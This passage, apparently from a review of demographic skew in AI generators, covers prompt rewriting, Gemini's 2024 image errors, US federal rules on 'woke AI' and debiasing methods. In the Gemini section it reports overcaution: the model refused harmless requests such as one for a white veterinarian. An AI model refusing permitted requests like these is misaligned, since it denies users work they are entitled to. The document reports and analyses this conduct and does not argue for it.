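| Clear-cut, such as gender, eyeglasses or denim | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| On a spectrum, such as smiling, youth or a loose fit | 3.25 | 4.73 |

The figures are averages over many attributes at their lowest values during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the classifier's boundary falls. Many faces are borderline between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in expression across all the pictures can change how many of them are classified, whereas few faces are borderline for wearing glasses.

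Small shifts in clear-cut attributes suggest that diffusion models can learn overall proportions well. But the measure ignores direction, so a shift towards an even split counts the same as amplification. The averages can also hide large relative changes in rare attributes such as baldness. Even without prompts, one common sampler produced larger shifts than another.

The study also could not test the link between gender and occupation. A model could keep men at the same share of all its pictures while making engineers more male and nurses more female. The colored-digit experiment by Kim and colleagues came closer to testing such a link, because its model received a digit as the prompt. Without guidance, that model's output was still only about 2 points from the data. Together, the two experiments make guidance a likely cause of the amplification in released generators, although both used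 data far simpler than LAION.

### Which settings show what the model learned

If the same model can seem to reduce or amplify a skew, it is unclear which output shows what the model learned. Roos and colleagues propose using the distribution that results from solving the denoising equations exactly, which a sampler approaches with a very large number of steps. This is a sensible choice for the number of steps, because numerical errors shrink towards zero as steps are added.

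Guidance has no such natural limit, but the obvious reference point is w = 0, where the system uses the prediction it learned from captioned pictures. Above zero, it combines two predictions that may not agree. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) points out that their difference corresponds to a true probability p(c | x) only if they are consistent under Bayes' rule. A guided output is therefore better described as a product of the model and its settings than as a sample from a distribution the model learned.

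Kim and colleagues split the total skew into the part present at a reference setting and the change that guidance adds. Seshadri and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion at a single guidance setting, so the amplification that remained after they matched the captions could come from either part. Repeating their comparison without guidance (w = 0) would help separate the two, although many of the resulting faces might be too distorted to label.

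## Rewriting prompts to vary people, and the Gemini errors of 2024

A developer can also change who appears in generated pictures by prompt rewriting, which changes the prompt but not the model, its guidance or its sampler. When someone types "a photo of a firefighter", software might change it to "a photo of a firefighter, a South Asian woman" and send only the longer version to the image model. Many outsiders believe that Google used prompt rewriting to vary the people in Gemini's pictures in February 2024, when the results became the best-known failure of an attempt to correct stereotypes in image models.

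### Supplying the missing word

The rewriting software, often a language model, checks whether a prompt describes a person but leaves gender or ethnicity unspecified. If so, it picks a term for the missing detail, adds it to the prompt and sends the new prompt to the image generator.

Suppose the software recognizes an open prompt with probability d and then asks for a woman with probability r. Without any rewriting, the image model draws a woman with probability s. If the model always obeys the added term, then

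share of women = d × r + (1 − d) × s

Women made up 10% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's images, so s = 0.1. If the system recognizes 80% of the prompts it should rewrite (d = 0.8) and specifies a woman in half of those (r = 0.5), the share rises to 42%. If it recognizes every such prompt, s drops out of the formula and the developer sets the share directly. The formula assumes that the generator draws the gender stated in the prompt. This is fairly realistic, since Stable Diffusion drew the gender stated in a caption 98% of the time.

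Rewriting prompts is cheap because it works on a finished model. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) compares it with two much more expensive alternatives, filtering billions of training images and fine-tuning the model.

But s is still 10%, and anyone who uses the model without the rewriter will see that. The model's associations still determine the added person's clothes, age and surroundings, unless the rewriter specifies those too.

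Deciding when to add a term is harder than adding it. "A firefighter" and "a 1943 German soldier" both leave ethnicity unstated, but history largely settles it for the soldier, and the software has to know that. Even a small error rate will show. Suppose one in 100 requests for people is historical in this sense, and the software wrongly varies one in ten of those. A service that handles a million such requests a day would produce 1,000 wrong pictures daily, and users can post any of them. (These numbers are invented.)

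### OpenAI's rewriting

OpenAI announced a correction of this kind for DALL·E 2 in July 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it applied "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender. After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the original percentage, but if "12 times" compares percentages of users, at most about 8% said so before the change. The announcement did not explain how the correction worked. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it inserted words such as "Black" or "female" into prompts without showing them to the user.

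OpenAI wanted the pictures to reflect the world's population, rather than the training data, the American workforce or equal shares. Adobe's generator favors ethnicities common in the region given in the user's profile, unless the prompt names an ethnicity, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. A local default still needs an exception for history, or a user in India who asks for German soldiers in 1943 could get pictures of Indian ones.

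For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI described its rewriting in more detail. ChatGPT already wrote the prompts for this model, expanding vague requests into detailed ones, so OpenAI could vary people by changing ChatGPT's instructions. It did so after an early trial in which the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. (In OpenAI's 2025 tests, only 14% of DALL·E 3's individuals were women. The trial used whatever its users asked for, which may explain the difference.)

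OpenAI reports that the early rewriting sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human. An added term could also change how someone else in the picture looked. In one example, a woman plays the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt described him as Asian, she tended to look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect.

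OpenAI scored six versions of the system on how closely they followed its idea of good rewriting. The scores only have meaning relative to each other:

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for variety | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, which achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. One of the reasons it cites is latency, since a second rewriting would have slowed down every request.

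In 2025, OpenAI planned to use more diverse examples in GPT-4o's post-training, which would change the model's own defaults. It is unclear from the plan whether ChatGPT also still rewrites prompts to vary the people in its images.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot on February 1, 2024. According to Google's announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, the feature was free, worked in English in most countries and ran on an updated version of the company's Imagen 2 model. A week later, Google released the chatbot in some regions under its new name, Gemini.

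On February 20, a user of X posted Gemini's results for "generate an image of a 1943 German soldier", according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024). The images showed Nazi-era troops of diverse ethnic backgrounds. A later post, which was widely shared, showed four portraits of "a Founding Father of America": a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man. The same account posted images of a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as pope.

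Other users complained that Gemini would not draw white people at all. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* cites the newsletter Stratechery, which found that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for white men.

No one knows how often any of this happened, because people mostly post the most striking results. Shortly before Google switched the feature off, a reporter for The Washington Post asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a few other unspecified people, and got white people each time. A handful of prompts can't establish a rate either, but these were the open prompts for which Google wanted variety. The correction therefore seems to have failed on some of the prompts it was meant for, while it altered historical figures.

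Google at first defended its aim of varying the people in generated images. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote on X that images for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, would continue to reflect Google's global users, and that Google would tune the system further for historical prompts. On February 22, Google announced a pause on generating all images of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes both the post and the announcement.

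Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation the next day. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show one. He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He said Gemini should have followed a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" as readily as one for "a Black teacher in a classroom". The altered soldiers and the refused veterinarians were therefore different faults, because users had specified race only in the requests for veterinarians. Raghavan did not explain what Google had tuned, or how the model grew more cautious within three weeks.

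On February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". The memo covered text as well as images, since Gemini had compared Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) printed the memo in full. Pichai promised updated product guidelines, better launch processes, and stronger evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

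PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks, but it took six months. On August 28, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. Google still didn't allow images of children or photorealistic images of identifiable people. In October, free users got Imagen 3 but still couldn't generate people, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024).

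### What Google had tuned

Raghavan never mentions prompt rewriting in his post. Outsiders inferred it from the pictures and from OpenAI's example. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding ethnicity terms to prompts, perhaps at random, or generating more pictures than it showed, say ten for every four, and putting those with darker-skinned people first.

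If two of the ten pictures showed darker-skinned people, reordering could make them half of the four that the user saw. But reordering can only promote pictures that the model has already generated. To show four Founding Fathers, none of them white, at least four of the ten pictures would have had to come out that way without any added term, which is unlikely for a model trained on ordinary pictures of them. The headdress also looks like the result of adding "Native American" to the prompt, since the model associates that costume with those words. The viral examples therefore fit rewriting better than reordering, although fine-tuning the image model might also have produced them.

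Platformer reported the rewriting as fact and advertised a podcast interview with Hassabis about the reasons for it. The most detailed description is in Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, a fiercely critical March 2024 article that relies on unnamed employees. In this account, Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained it on examples from a third model, which followed pages of instructions about diversity. The small model might turn "show me an auto mechanic" into separate prompts for an Asian mechanic, a Black female mechanic and a Native American mechanic. A diffusion model then drew the pictures, with safety checks before and after.

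This account is compatible with Google's, because Google could have "tuned" the rewriting model. OpenAI used the same verb for its changes to ChatGPT's rewriting. But Google did not confirm any of the details in its post.

### Error, haste or politics

Albergotti considered the episode a technical mistake in the software around the model, and wrote that nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* likewise attributes the images to technical errors and automated procedures, whose results seemed to confirm what conspiracy-minded people already believed. The German soldiers are the best evidence for this view. It is hard to think of a political reason to depict Nazis as Black, but a rule that varied people regardless of context would do so automatically.

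Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, said the errors were "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that the team probably lacked the resources to solve it in time. A tester with a list of famous historical figures would probably have found the fault within an hour. Solana, citing anonymous sources, reported that people warned the team before launch. If that is true, Google's problem was less a lack of testing than a decision to launch anyway.

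In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees blamed the errors on the company's politics and said its culture put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of excellence. One of Solana's sources estimated that the team spent half its engineering hours on diversity, which would mean that Google's version of the method took a lot of engineering time.

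Krawczyk's post shows that Google's values influenced its goal. Google also had a commercial reason to vary people, since a chatbot usually doesn't know who is using it, and a range of pictures is more likely to include one that suits the user. Neither motive explains why the system varied the people in pictures of the German army. The evidence best supports the view that Google deliberately chose variety, applied it without enough regard for context, and released the system without fixing the obvious failures.

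The refusals are harder to judge. If Gemini drew Black couples but refused to draw white ones, a safety filter could have learned to treat the two requests differently by accident, for instance because requests for "white" people appeared more often alongside racist text in its training data. Google could also have written guidelines that treated them differently on purpose. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to depict any group, but his short explanation does not show how the refusals came about.

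### The cost in historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues soon measured the problem more systematically in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but not Gemini, because Google had switched off its images of people. They assembled 756 test cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. They used GPT-4o to propose the events and to label, from Wikipedia passages, which races or genders were involved. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

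The researchers requested each picture with and without an instruction to vary the people. In one version of the instruction they asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", and in the other they stated that anyone could be a participant regardless of gender, skin color or race. They then used software to sort the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

One score is the share of groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone at an event was White and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian faces, two of the seven groups are wrong and the score is 71%. The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race, with the researchers' diversity measure converted into the number of groups beyond those actually involved:

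| Prompt | Groups correctly included or left out | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of" skin color or race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The instructions reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points, or a little over half a group per picture. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. In about 35% of the race cases, DALL·E 3's pictures became both more varied and less accurate.

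DALL·E 3 got more than a third of the groups wrong even without an instruction. Some of these errors probably come from the face software, because one misread face can make a whole group count as wrong. If OpenAI's own rewriting was active during the test, it would also have added variety to the plain prompts. Every row used the same software, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the scores themselves.

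Wan and colleagues emphasize a larger figure, a 182% increase in the divergence from real diversity levels. This figure averages increases of 50% and 63% for race with increases of more than 300% for gender, where the starting value was only 5.2%. The race results are safer to rely on, because the gender results also seem to contain a copying error. For one instruction, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical gender scores on all four measures, to two decimal places.

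The test applied the instructions to every historical prompt, whether or not variety made sense. It therefore measures the errors caused by a rule with no exceptions, close to the one Google described. A rewriter that reliably recognized historical prompts would avoid most of these errors.

To correct this, Wan and colleagues had a language model establish who took part in the event before it wrote the image prompt. Telling the model only to "think step by step" restored most of the lost accuracy for race but not for gender. The model could note that only men had been present and still plan how to include women. Giving it relevant passages from Wikipedia worked better, and for race the results were more accurate than with no diversity instruction.

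That comparison favors the method because the researchers found the passages with the same kind of search they had used to create the answer key. The gain would probably be smaller for events that Wikipedia covers badly. The method also adds a search and another model call to every picture, and its prompts were so long that Stable Diffusion failed to draw meaningful pictures from them.

Newer systems may make fewer of these mistakes, since GPT-4o did somewhat better than DALL·E 3 on OpenAI's own test of prompts with fixed demographics.

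Image generators can also produce inaccurate pictures when prompts are not rewritten. The Washington Post found that Stable Diffusion XL drew only non-white people, mostly with dark skin, as recipients of social services, although 63% of Americans who received food stamps were white. The newspaper also points out that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. An occasional Black Viking is therefore not necessarily an error, but a set of Vikings with no white people misrepresents the proportions.

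### A federal order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which gives the example of "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Google, but the details match the Gemini pictures. It attributes the changes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, while Google attributed them to its failure to foresee exceptions.

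The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must prioritize historical accuracy, among other things. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A published instruction to vary people would be easier to defend than a hidden one. It might still cause trouble, because the order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, and that phrase covers rewriting a prompt for an unspecified doctor as well as one for a Founding Father.

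The order defines a language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so its binding rule does not clearly apply to image generators, even though its leading example is about one. Systems like ChatGPT, in which a language model writes the image prompt, are a borderline case.

In December 2025, the White House budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The guidance required agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies may also ask vendors about system prompts and the results of bias tests. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026, the Department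 of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied the requirements to that department's purchases.

The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, has also drafted a standard contract clause. A June 2026 revision no longer mentions DEI, according to *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026) by the law firm Venable. It still forbids contractors to embed ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. The agency invited written comments until August 3 (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*).

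EPIC, a privacy organization, and its coalition partners objected that the draft leaves "ideological neutrality" undefined and lets the government test models against its own benchmarks. An administration could then press developers to make their models suit its politics. For example, a duty to be neutral does not determine whether a generator's pictures of people should reflect its training data, reflect the actual workforce or show different groups in equal shares.

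### White volunteers and grass-roofed huts

The order was a response to overcorrection, but a later complaint about Google's image models concerned an ordinary stereotype. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* reported on tens of requests to Google's newest image model for "volunteer helps children in Africa". All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. The tool sometimes added large charities' logos to its pictures of humanitarian aid.

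The problem had already appeared outside Google. In Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024), researchers recall that in 2023 they found white saviors and suffering Black and Brown people in Midjourney's pictures of global health.

The prompt leaves the volunteer's gender and ethnicity open, so by the standard Google set out in 2024, the user should have seen a range of people. A rewriter that acted on every unspecified person would have varied the volunteer. Google may have stopped using a rewriter, if it ever used one, or may have restricted it so much that it no longer acts on prompts like this, but one prompt isn't enough to tell which. Varying the volunteer would not have removed the huts. Meanwhile, Gemini 2.5 made most of the engineers in its written profiles women, so Google's text and image models departed from reality in different directions.

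Google has given only a general account of how it fixed the 2024 problem. It credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles" for allowing Gemini to generate images of people again. It did not explain in the announcement how the system chooses a person when the prompt leaves the choice open, or how it recognizes a prompt for which variety would be wrong. The model cards for Google's newer image generators give no demographic results, so they don't show how well any such method works.

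The technology has also changed. According to a description quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Nano Banana, unlike Imagen 4, generates a picture as a sequence of 1,290 tokens. In principle, a model that handles both language and pictures could use information about the German army from its training when generating a picture, without a separate system to rewrite the prompt. Whether it also varies the people it shows when a prompt asks for a volunteer without describing one depends on what its developers trained it to do.

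## Changing the data, the model or the sampler

Rewriting prompts doesn't change a model's associations, and as Google found in 2024, it can add variety where it doesn't belong. Developers can also change the training data, adjust the finished model, or change how the software draws an output from it. Changing the data affects everything the model learns, but it is the most expensive option because it requires retraining the model.

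### Balancing the training data

OpenAI gave some of DALL·E 2's training images extra weight to undo the effects of its filters, and a developer could use the same method to reach a chosen balance between groups. If 20 of 100 photos of doctors show women, counting each of those 20 four times gives women and men equal weight. The method needs a gender label for every photo and a full training run. Smith and colleagues note that retraining an image model from scratch is often too expensive, and that curating the data may leave the model less able to handle new kinds of request.

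Weighting by gender also balances only gender. Suppose the 100 photos break down as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Doctors | Photos | After counting women four times |
|---|---|---|
| Older men | 60 | 60 |
| Younger men | 20 | 20 |
| Older women | 4 | 16 |
| Younger women | 16 | 64 |

Women now have 80 of the 160 units of weight, and older doctors have 76. Gender and age each look almost even when checked separately, although three-quarters of the men are older and four-fifths of the women are younger. The developer could weight each combination separately, but a photo of an older woman would then count 15 times as much as one of an older man, and the model would train on the same four women over and over. With two genders, three age groups and four racial groups, every job has 24 combinations, many with few photos or none.

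Nor does weighting change how the photos portray men and women, such as who smiles.

In text, developers can swap the gendered words instead. When Nadkarni and colleagues reversed the stereotypical pronouns in a stretch of OLMo 2's training data, the model's bias shrank. A less drastic method keeps each sentence and adds a swapped copy, so 75 uses of "he" and 25 of "she" become 100 of each. Every description of a woman then also appears with a man, which evens out the descriptions too. But the software has to change names, titles and pronouns consistently, and it will produce some nonsense, such as a man giving birth, and some false statements about real people. Photos have no easy equivalent, because swapping the person would require another image model, which has its own defaults.

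Captions are easier to change than photos. By the earlier estimate for LAION, about half of the captions for engineers indicate gender, and women appear in 40% of the images with those captions but only 10% of the rest. If software removed the gender words from a random half of those captions, then out of every 1,000 images, 750 would have captions with no stated gender, showing 150 women and 600 men. A model that copied those proportions would draw women for 20% of plain requests for an engineer, up from 10%. Removing every gender word would raise the share to 25%, but the model would no longer learn what "female engineer" means. New captions can't raise the share further, because only 25% of the images show women.

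### Fine-tuning towards a target

Adjusting a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one. In a method that Shen and colleagues presented in 2024, the developer chooses what share of the faces should belong to each demographic group and generates batches of pictures from neutral prompts. A classifier labels the faces, and a loss measures how far each batch is from the target shares. Training reduces the loss by adjusting a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation. The developer does this training once, and generating each picture afterwards takes about as much computing as before.

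d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, compared this method with several others on Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly using scores that other researchers had published for the same test. The test uses pictures of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists and measures the distance from equal shares. For two genders, with p as the share of women, the distance is

d = √2 × |p − ½|

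It is 0 for an even split and 0.71 if everyone has the same gender. The maximum is slightly higher with more groups. FID is the error score for picture quality, so lower is better.

| Method | Gender | Race | Age | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.564 | 0.558 | 0.752 | 120 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.050 | 0.198 | 0.746 | 161 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.401 | 0.049 | 99 to 120 |
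| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 111 to 115 |

Fine-tuning reduced the average gender skew from about 40 percentage points to under 4 and the racial skew by almost two-thirds, but the age skew barely changed. The published results give one FID for all three attributes, so they probably describe a single fine-tuned model. If so, that model became nearly balanced by gender while almost everyone in its pictures stayed in the same age group.

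The loss of picture quality is less certain. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) reports another comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six jobs. Shen and colleagues' method changed FID only from 275 to 278, well within the variation between runs. It also reduced gender imbalance less, roughly halving an imbalance score from 0.73 to 0.38. The two comparisons used different jobs and prompts, and both were reported by researchers promoting a rival method.

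### Editing single associations

Weight editing changes one association at a time, such as the link between "doctor" and men. It alters the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. In Unified Concept Editing, the developer specifies a concept to change and what it should resemble, and a formula gives the new weights without further training.

This takes little compute, but Kim, Kim and Baik found only small effects. Unified Concept Editing left gender imbalance at 0.78, no better than the original 0.73, and reduced racial imbalance from 0.54 to 0.44. An earlier editing method, TIME, reached 0.65 for gender and 0.39 for race. The pictures from Unified Concept Editing stayed closest to the originals, but a method that changed nothing would score best on that measure. The results may also depend on which words the researchers chose to edit.

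DiffLens edits the network's internal activity, rather than its weights, during image generation. It uses labeled images to find the internal features that represent an attribute such as gender. In the test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced gender and age skew very effectively but left most of the racial skew. The results on gender and age suggest that labeled examples are worth having when a developer can get them.

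Even when a generator shows the right numbers of men and women in a job, its network may still associate gender with that job. Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025), in *BiasMap*, mapped which parts of a picture the network associates with a gender word and which with a job word. They divided the area where the two maps overlap by the total area they cover. They report that existing remedies often narrow the gap in counts without separating the two maps. This measure is hard to interpret because in any picture of a female doctor, the woman and the doctor occupy the same pixels.

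### Training language models for variety

A developer can fine-tune a language model on example answers in the proportions the output should have. Skobelev and colleagues did this with survey responses and measured how often a model's answers matched each other. About 3,000 examples were enough to bring all four models within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. Fewer examples could move a model further from that rate. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to it, but early in training its answers to one survey matched each other 2.22 times as often as people's answers did.

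These were multiple-choice opinions. To correct the gender of fictional engineers the same way, a developer would need thousands of example stories in which a chosen share of the engineers are women, and similar examples for other jobs if the correction did not carry over to them.

Collecting more preference data of the usual kind is unlikely to help, because if raters favor familiar text, additional ratings measure that preference more precisely but don't remove it. The loss of variety also depends on the task. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study in which preference training made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on answers to general instructions.

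Jang and colleagues suggest two changes to training, neither of which they tested. The first is to reward answers as a group. When training scores one answer at a time, the best strategy is to repeat the highest-scoring answer. A reward for a group of ten stories could instead fall if the nurse in every story were a woman. The second is a loss that compares a model's repeated answers with a distribution stated in the prompt.

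### Steering a picture as it forms

A sampler can also push each picture towards a chosen group during denoising, without changing the model's weights. Kim, Kim and Baik's method, published in July 2026, starts with a quick preview of each picture. CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, ranks the previews by how closely they match "male" or "female", and the software assigns half of them to each gender. During the first half of denoising, the software repeatedly estimates the finished picture and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt to move the estimate towards the assigned gender. Two penalties keep the picture close to the requested job and the numbers close to their original values.

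*Debias Anything*, from October 2026, trains a small network, called an adapter, to predict from the image model's internal activity how an image-text model similar to CLIP would represent the final picture. This avoids estimating the picture itself, because early estimates are blurry averages. An operator describes each group in a sentence, such as "a photo of a woman". At every step, the software assigns each picture in a batch to the group it already resembles most, as far as the quotas allow, and pushes it toward that group. A second term favors unusual pictures, to restore some of the variety that the pushing removes.

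| | CLIP-guided steering | Debias Anything |
|---|---|---|
| Image models | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, two models of celebrity faces |
| Attributes | Gender, race (three groups) | Gender, race, age; eyeglasses on celebrity faces |
| Labeled images of the attribute | Not needed | Not needed |
| Preparation | None | 50,000 generated pictures and 11 hours of training per image model |
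| Gender skew, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 to 0.09 | 0.564 to 0.200 |
| Racial skew, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.54 to 0.14 | 0.558 to 0.195 |
| Time per picture | 37.3 seconds, up from 3.2 | About 1.1 seconds, on different hardware |

The two sets of scores use different formulas, jobs and racial groups, so the larger drop on the left doesn't prove that CLIP-guided steering is better. The difference in computing time is clearer. Making every picture take almost 12 times as long would be hard to justify in a popular product, while an adapter takes less than a day to prepare and then works for any attribute an operator can describe.

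Neither method seems to damage the pictures much. CLIP-guided steering improved FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 259 to 226 in the gender test. But the reference photos came from FairFace, which was built to be balanced by race, gender and age, so more balanced pictures would resemble it more closely whatever their quality. With a differently worded prompt, FID rose from 275 to 304. That comparison probably contains a copying error, because its scores for the unsteered model are identical to those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in another table.

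*Debias Anything* had uneven results across jobs. Doctors ended up within 2 percentage points of an even split between men and women and firefighters within about 7, while nurses were still 71% women and receptionists 77%. d'Audiffret and colleagues explain that steering can only favor pictures the model can produce, and Stable Diffusion almost never draws a male nurse unless the prompt specifies one. Steering is therefore weakest for the most extreme stereotypes. It can also have side effects. On celebrity faces, changing how many people wore glasses also changed the balance of men and women.

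Both methods fill quotas across a batch of images, but someone who asks for a picture of one nurse gets only one image. The software would then have to choose a demographic group at random and steer the image toward it, even if the image had started to show someone from a different group.

### Drawing first and writing afterwards

Language models describe distributions much better than they sample from them, so a user can prompt the model for a distribution and use ordinary software to sample from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the prompt requests several answers with their probabilities and a program picks one at random, using those probabilities. If the model's output gives 20% as the share of engineers who are women, the program picks a woman one time in five and prompts the model to write about her.

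Jang and colleagues found that having gpt-4o work through a sampling procedure step by step hardly reduced its errors, so a program still has to make the random draw. They also tested two ways of getting a distribution of answers to 100 American survey questions. In the usual method, gpt-4o answered each question as 100 different people, and the resulting distribution was 0.46 away from the real one in total variation distance. Asking once for the whole distribution reduced the error to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the model described the distribution worst, the error was 0.34, against 0.49 for the usual method. For uses that need a separate answer from each simulated person, randomly varying the wording and the order of the options reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost.

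An error of 0.22 still puts more than a fifth of the probability in the wrong place, and the program will reproduce the model's errors. If the model's output puts women at 5% of engineers, one story in 20 will feature a woman, and if it gives 50% because the question looks like a test of bias, half will. Jang and colleagues warn that nobody can check the stated distribution for a new population without real data. They did not test the gender or race of characters.

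Asking a model to state probabilities may add little to asking it for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers to simple questions was 92.8% when it was asked for a plain list of up to 100 answers, but 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The gap was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Verbalized sampling may also vary the facts of a story more than its style. *Synonymix* (2026) used it to generate life stories, and details such as a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor" kept recurring.

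Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, moved the draw into the sampler. They studied LLaDA and Dream, two language models that start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, LLaDA's default sampler proposes a word for every blank and keeps the most probable ones, so a less common pronoun is less likely to be kept. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a manager being a woman, but only 21% of its stories about managers featured a woman.

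Fork-First Sampling, the proposed remedy, takes the model's probabilities for the first pronoun before the model has written anything. It draws "she", "he" or "they" from those probabilities or from a chosen target, inserts the pronoun, and lets the model fill in the rest. When the target was equal shares for women and men, the results came within 0.6 points of it on LLaDA and 1.4 on Dream. The stories also became slightly more fluent, and the method added about 2% to the computation.

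Stating the gender in the prompt met the target just as well, but it made the stories less fluent. About 3% of them described the character's gender as unusual, compared with under 0.5% for Fork-First Sampling. Mentioning gender in a prompt can therefore change a story's subject as well as its characters. However, Fork-First Sampling doesn't yet handle gender conveyed by a name.

### Old models and current products

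Most of this evidence comes from models that few people still use. The fine-tuning, editing and steering results for images all come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 or from small models of faces. Newer open models such as FLUX.2 have a different design, so methods that worked on the older models may not work on them. Only the developer could apply these methods to a closed system, and steering by denoising step would have to be redesigned for GPT-4o's image generator, which builds a picture piece by piece.

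Asking for a distribution works through an ordinary chat interface, and it has been the most successful of these remedies on a commercial model. But the test was about opinions and used gpt-4o, a model from 2024. The public evidence for reweighting data in a commercial image generator comes from DALL·E 2, which is even older. Developers may be using other methods from this list without publishing the results.

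### A hundred nurses

Except when it simply follows the model's own probabilities, each of these remedies needs a target. Suppose a user asks for 100 pictures of nurses, and that women are 85% of nurses in the country and 70% in the user's city (both figures are invented). *Debias Anything* produced 71% women for nurses, and the last column compares that result with each target:

| Target | Women | Men | If 71 of the nurses are women |
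|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 21 too many |
| National workforce | 85 | 15 | 14 too few |
| User's city | 70 | 30 | 1 too many |

The same pictures look like an unfinished correction, an overcorrection or a near-perfect match, depending on which distribution they are compared with. D'Audiffret and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce a distribution but can't determine which one is fair, and that an operator could use it to set a group's share to zero instead of one half.

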